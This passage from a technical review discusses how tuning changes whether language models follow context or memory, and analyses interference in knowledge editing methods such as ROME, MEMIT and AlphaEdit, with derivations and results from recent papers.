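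| Model | Short sentence, before → after tuning | Longer passage, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow short, unsupported claims but hardly changes their response to a coherent passage. Part of this difference arises because percentages have little room to move near 100%. Llama's log-odds of following the context drop by 1.8 for short sentences and 1.0 for passages. If the drop for passages had also been 1.8, Llama would still have followed 91% of them. Qwen went from following every passage to rejecting about 93 of 764, which is a larger change in log-odds than for short sentences. The results therefore don't rule out the general shift away from the context that the theory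 predicts, although its size varies with the wording and the model.

They also found that mostly the same attention heads determined whether a model relied on context or memory before and after tuning. Disabling the five most important context heads reduced context reliance in the untuned models by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. This fits the proof's account of finetuning as changing the strength of existing routes. It doesn't show whether the change happened in the key-query matrices, and two versions of each model are too few to show a rise and fall.

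Some models rely heavily on context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single context at least 94% of the time, even when it contradicted facts they were very certain about. Comparisons of models before and after tuning leave out the strongest commercial models because their developers don't release the untuned versions.

### Why an edit spreads to other facts

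Knowledge editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP, on the assumption that it works as an associative memory. The MLP's activations at the last token of the subject's name form a key $k$, and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. A rank-one edit gives the key $k_e$ a new value $v_e$ by adding an outer product $u\,a^\top$ to $W$. The edit succeeds if $u=v_e-Wk_e$ and $a^\top k_e=1$. For any other key $k_j$, the output changes by $(a^\top k_j)\,u$, so the fact stored under $k_j$ stays the same only if $a^\top k_j=0$.

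The method chooses $a$ to disturb existing facts as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are a sample of existing keys and $C=KK^\top$, the total squared change in their values is $\|u\|^2\,a^\top C a$. The vector that minimises this while keeping $a^\top k_e=1$ is proportional to $C^{-1}k_e$. The edit therefore changes the value of $k_j$ by $u$ times

$$p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}.$$

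Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* to analyse long sequences of edits. The coefficient is zero when the two keys are orthogonal after whitening, which here is based on the sampled keys instead of the vocabulary.

Keys that are orthogonal in the ordinary sense can still interfere. Suppose the sample contains the keys $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 8 and 2. Editing the value stored for $(2,1)$ doesn't affect the value for $(2,-1)$, although the keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A new key $(1,-2)$ is orthogonal to $(2,1)$, but $p$ is −0.75, so the edit changes its value in the opposite direction to the target's, by three quarters as much.

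*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) explains that these methods rely on unrelated facts having statistically independent keys, which makes the whitened inner product between those keys about zero. Independence guarantees this only on average, so a particular pair of keys can still overlap strongly.

### Overlaps between real facts

Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for all pairs among 128 subjects in 11 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 13B. Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps, most of them close to zero but a few very large. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, $p$ was above 0.95 for the pair formed by the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues report that an edit in that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French.

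They attribute such pairs to related knowledge, since both men were native Russian speakers. Spelling seems a more likely cause, because the names share a first name and an ending, and a key taken at the last token in the first layer reflects little beyond the nearby tokens. Another pair with $p=1.00$ in GPT-J, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", also shares an ending. Editing a later layer might avoid these collisions, though Hu and colleagues found other overlaps there.

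They also report that larger models store facts more orthogonally, but their evidence for this is indirect. They measure the kurtosis of the overlaps, which is higher when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis doesn't change if every overlap doubles, so a higher value doesn't by itself mean that the typical overlap is smaller. Whitening also pushes vectors towards right angles regardless of what a model has learned, as in the dispute over nested concepts. In Llama 3 8B, the angles clustered around 90 degrees only after whitening. The whitened angles are still the relevant measurement for editing, because the editing formula uses the whitened product, but they are weak evidence that models store facts orthogonally without whitening.

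Small overlaps matter after many edits. Suppose $p$ is typically 0.01 and all edits are equally large. If their effects have random signs and directions, it takes about 10,000 edits to change an unedited fact as much as a direct edit would, because the combined effect grows with the square root of the number of edits. If they all push the same way, 100 edits are enough. Hu and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which corresponds to the second case, although the overlaps they measured average about zero. In practice, ROME and MEMIT severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. Large overlaps between some facts could contribute, as could later edits that have to correct interference from earlier ones.

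### Edits that avoid overlap

*AlphaEdit* (2024) is meant to remove the interference by allowing only updates $\Delta$ with $\Delta K_0=0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys of facts to preserve. Such an update leaves those facts unchanged. But if the preserved keys span the whole space, as the two sampled keys did in the example, the only permitted update is zero. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that real keys typically span the whole space. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which the preserved keys have very small components as if those components were zero. This introduces small errors that accumulate with each edit. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the disturbance to preserved facts kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no such constraint.

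Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's constraint does very little at its default setting. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it removes only a few dozen directions, and switching it off hardly changed the results. A separate penalty on the size of the update had a much larger effect. Making the constraint stricter protected unrelated facts better, but more edits failed. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that this happens because the constraint also removes much of the edit when the edited key lies mainly in directions that existing facts use.

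Avoiding the keys of earlier edits is more practical, because there are far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues show that including these keys in $C$ reduces both the overlap between successive updates and the total change to the weights. When they used random keys instead as a control, the weights also changed somewhat less, but the edits were less successful, so the benefit doesn't come only from a stronger penalty. Their method still worked after 10,000 edits, when the success rate of most other methods was close to zero.

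Yang and colleagues' method also penalises changes along the keys of earlier edits. To protect the model's other knowledge, it replaces the orthogonality constraint with a penalty on changing the weights that matter most for predictions. In a test of successive edits to Llama 3, it averaged 88.8 across edit success, generalisation to paraphrases and preservation of other facts, compared with 87.7 for AlphaEdit and 49.4 for MEMIT. So an editing method can limit the damage from overlap without making its updates orthogonal to everything the model knows.

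Another approach changes the values instead of the keys. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) proves that if the intended changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ of two edits are orthogonal, the weight updates $u_1 a_1^\top$ and $u_2 a_2^\top$ are too, because their inner product is $(u_1^\top u_2)(a_1^\top a_2)$. This protects the first edit only partially, since if the keys overlap, the second edit still changes the first fact's value. But that change is orthogonal to the one the first edit made, so it doesn't directly undo it.

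*AnyEdit++* (2026) stores a long passage in segments, each with its own key, so the choice of where to split the text affects the keys. In Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring segments of fixed length often had very similar keys and overwrote each other. Splitting the text where the next word was surprising made the keys more orthogonal.

Researchers still disagree about whether overlap is the main reason repeated editing fails. Hu and colleagues call it the fundamental reason, whereas *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes the failure to damage to the dominant directions of the weight matrices. The explanations are compatible if overlapping edits cause that damage. Researchers could distinguish between them by computing $p$ before a sequence of edits and checking whether the facts with the largest predicted interference fail first.
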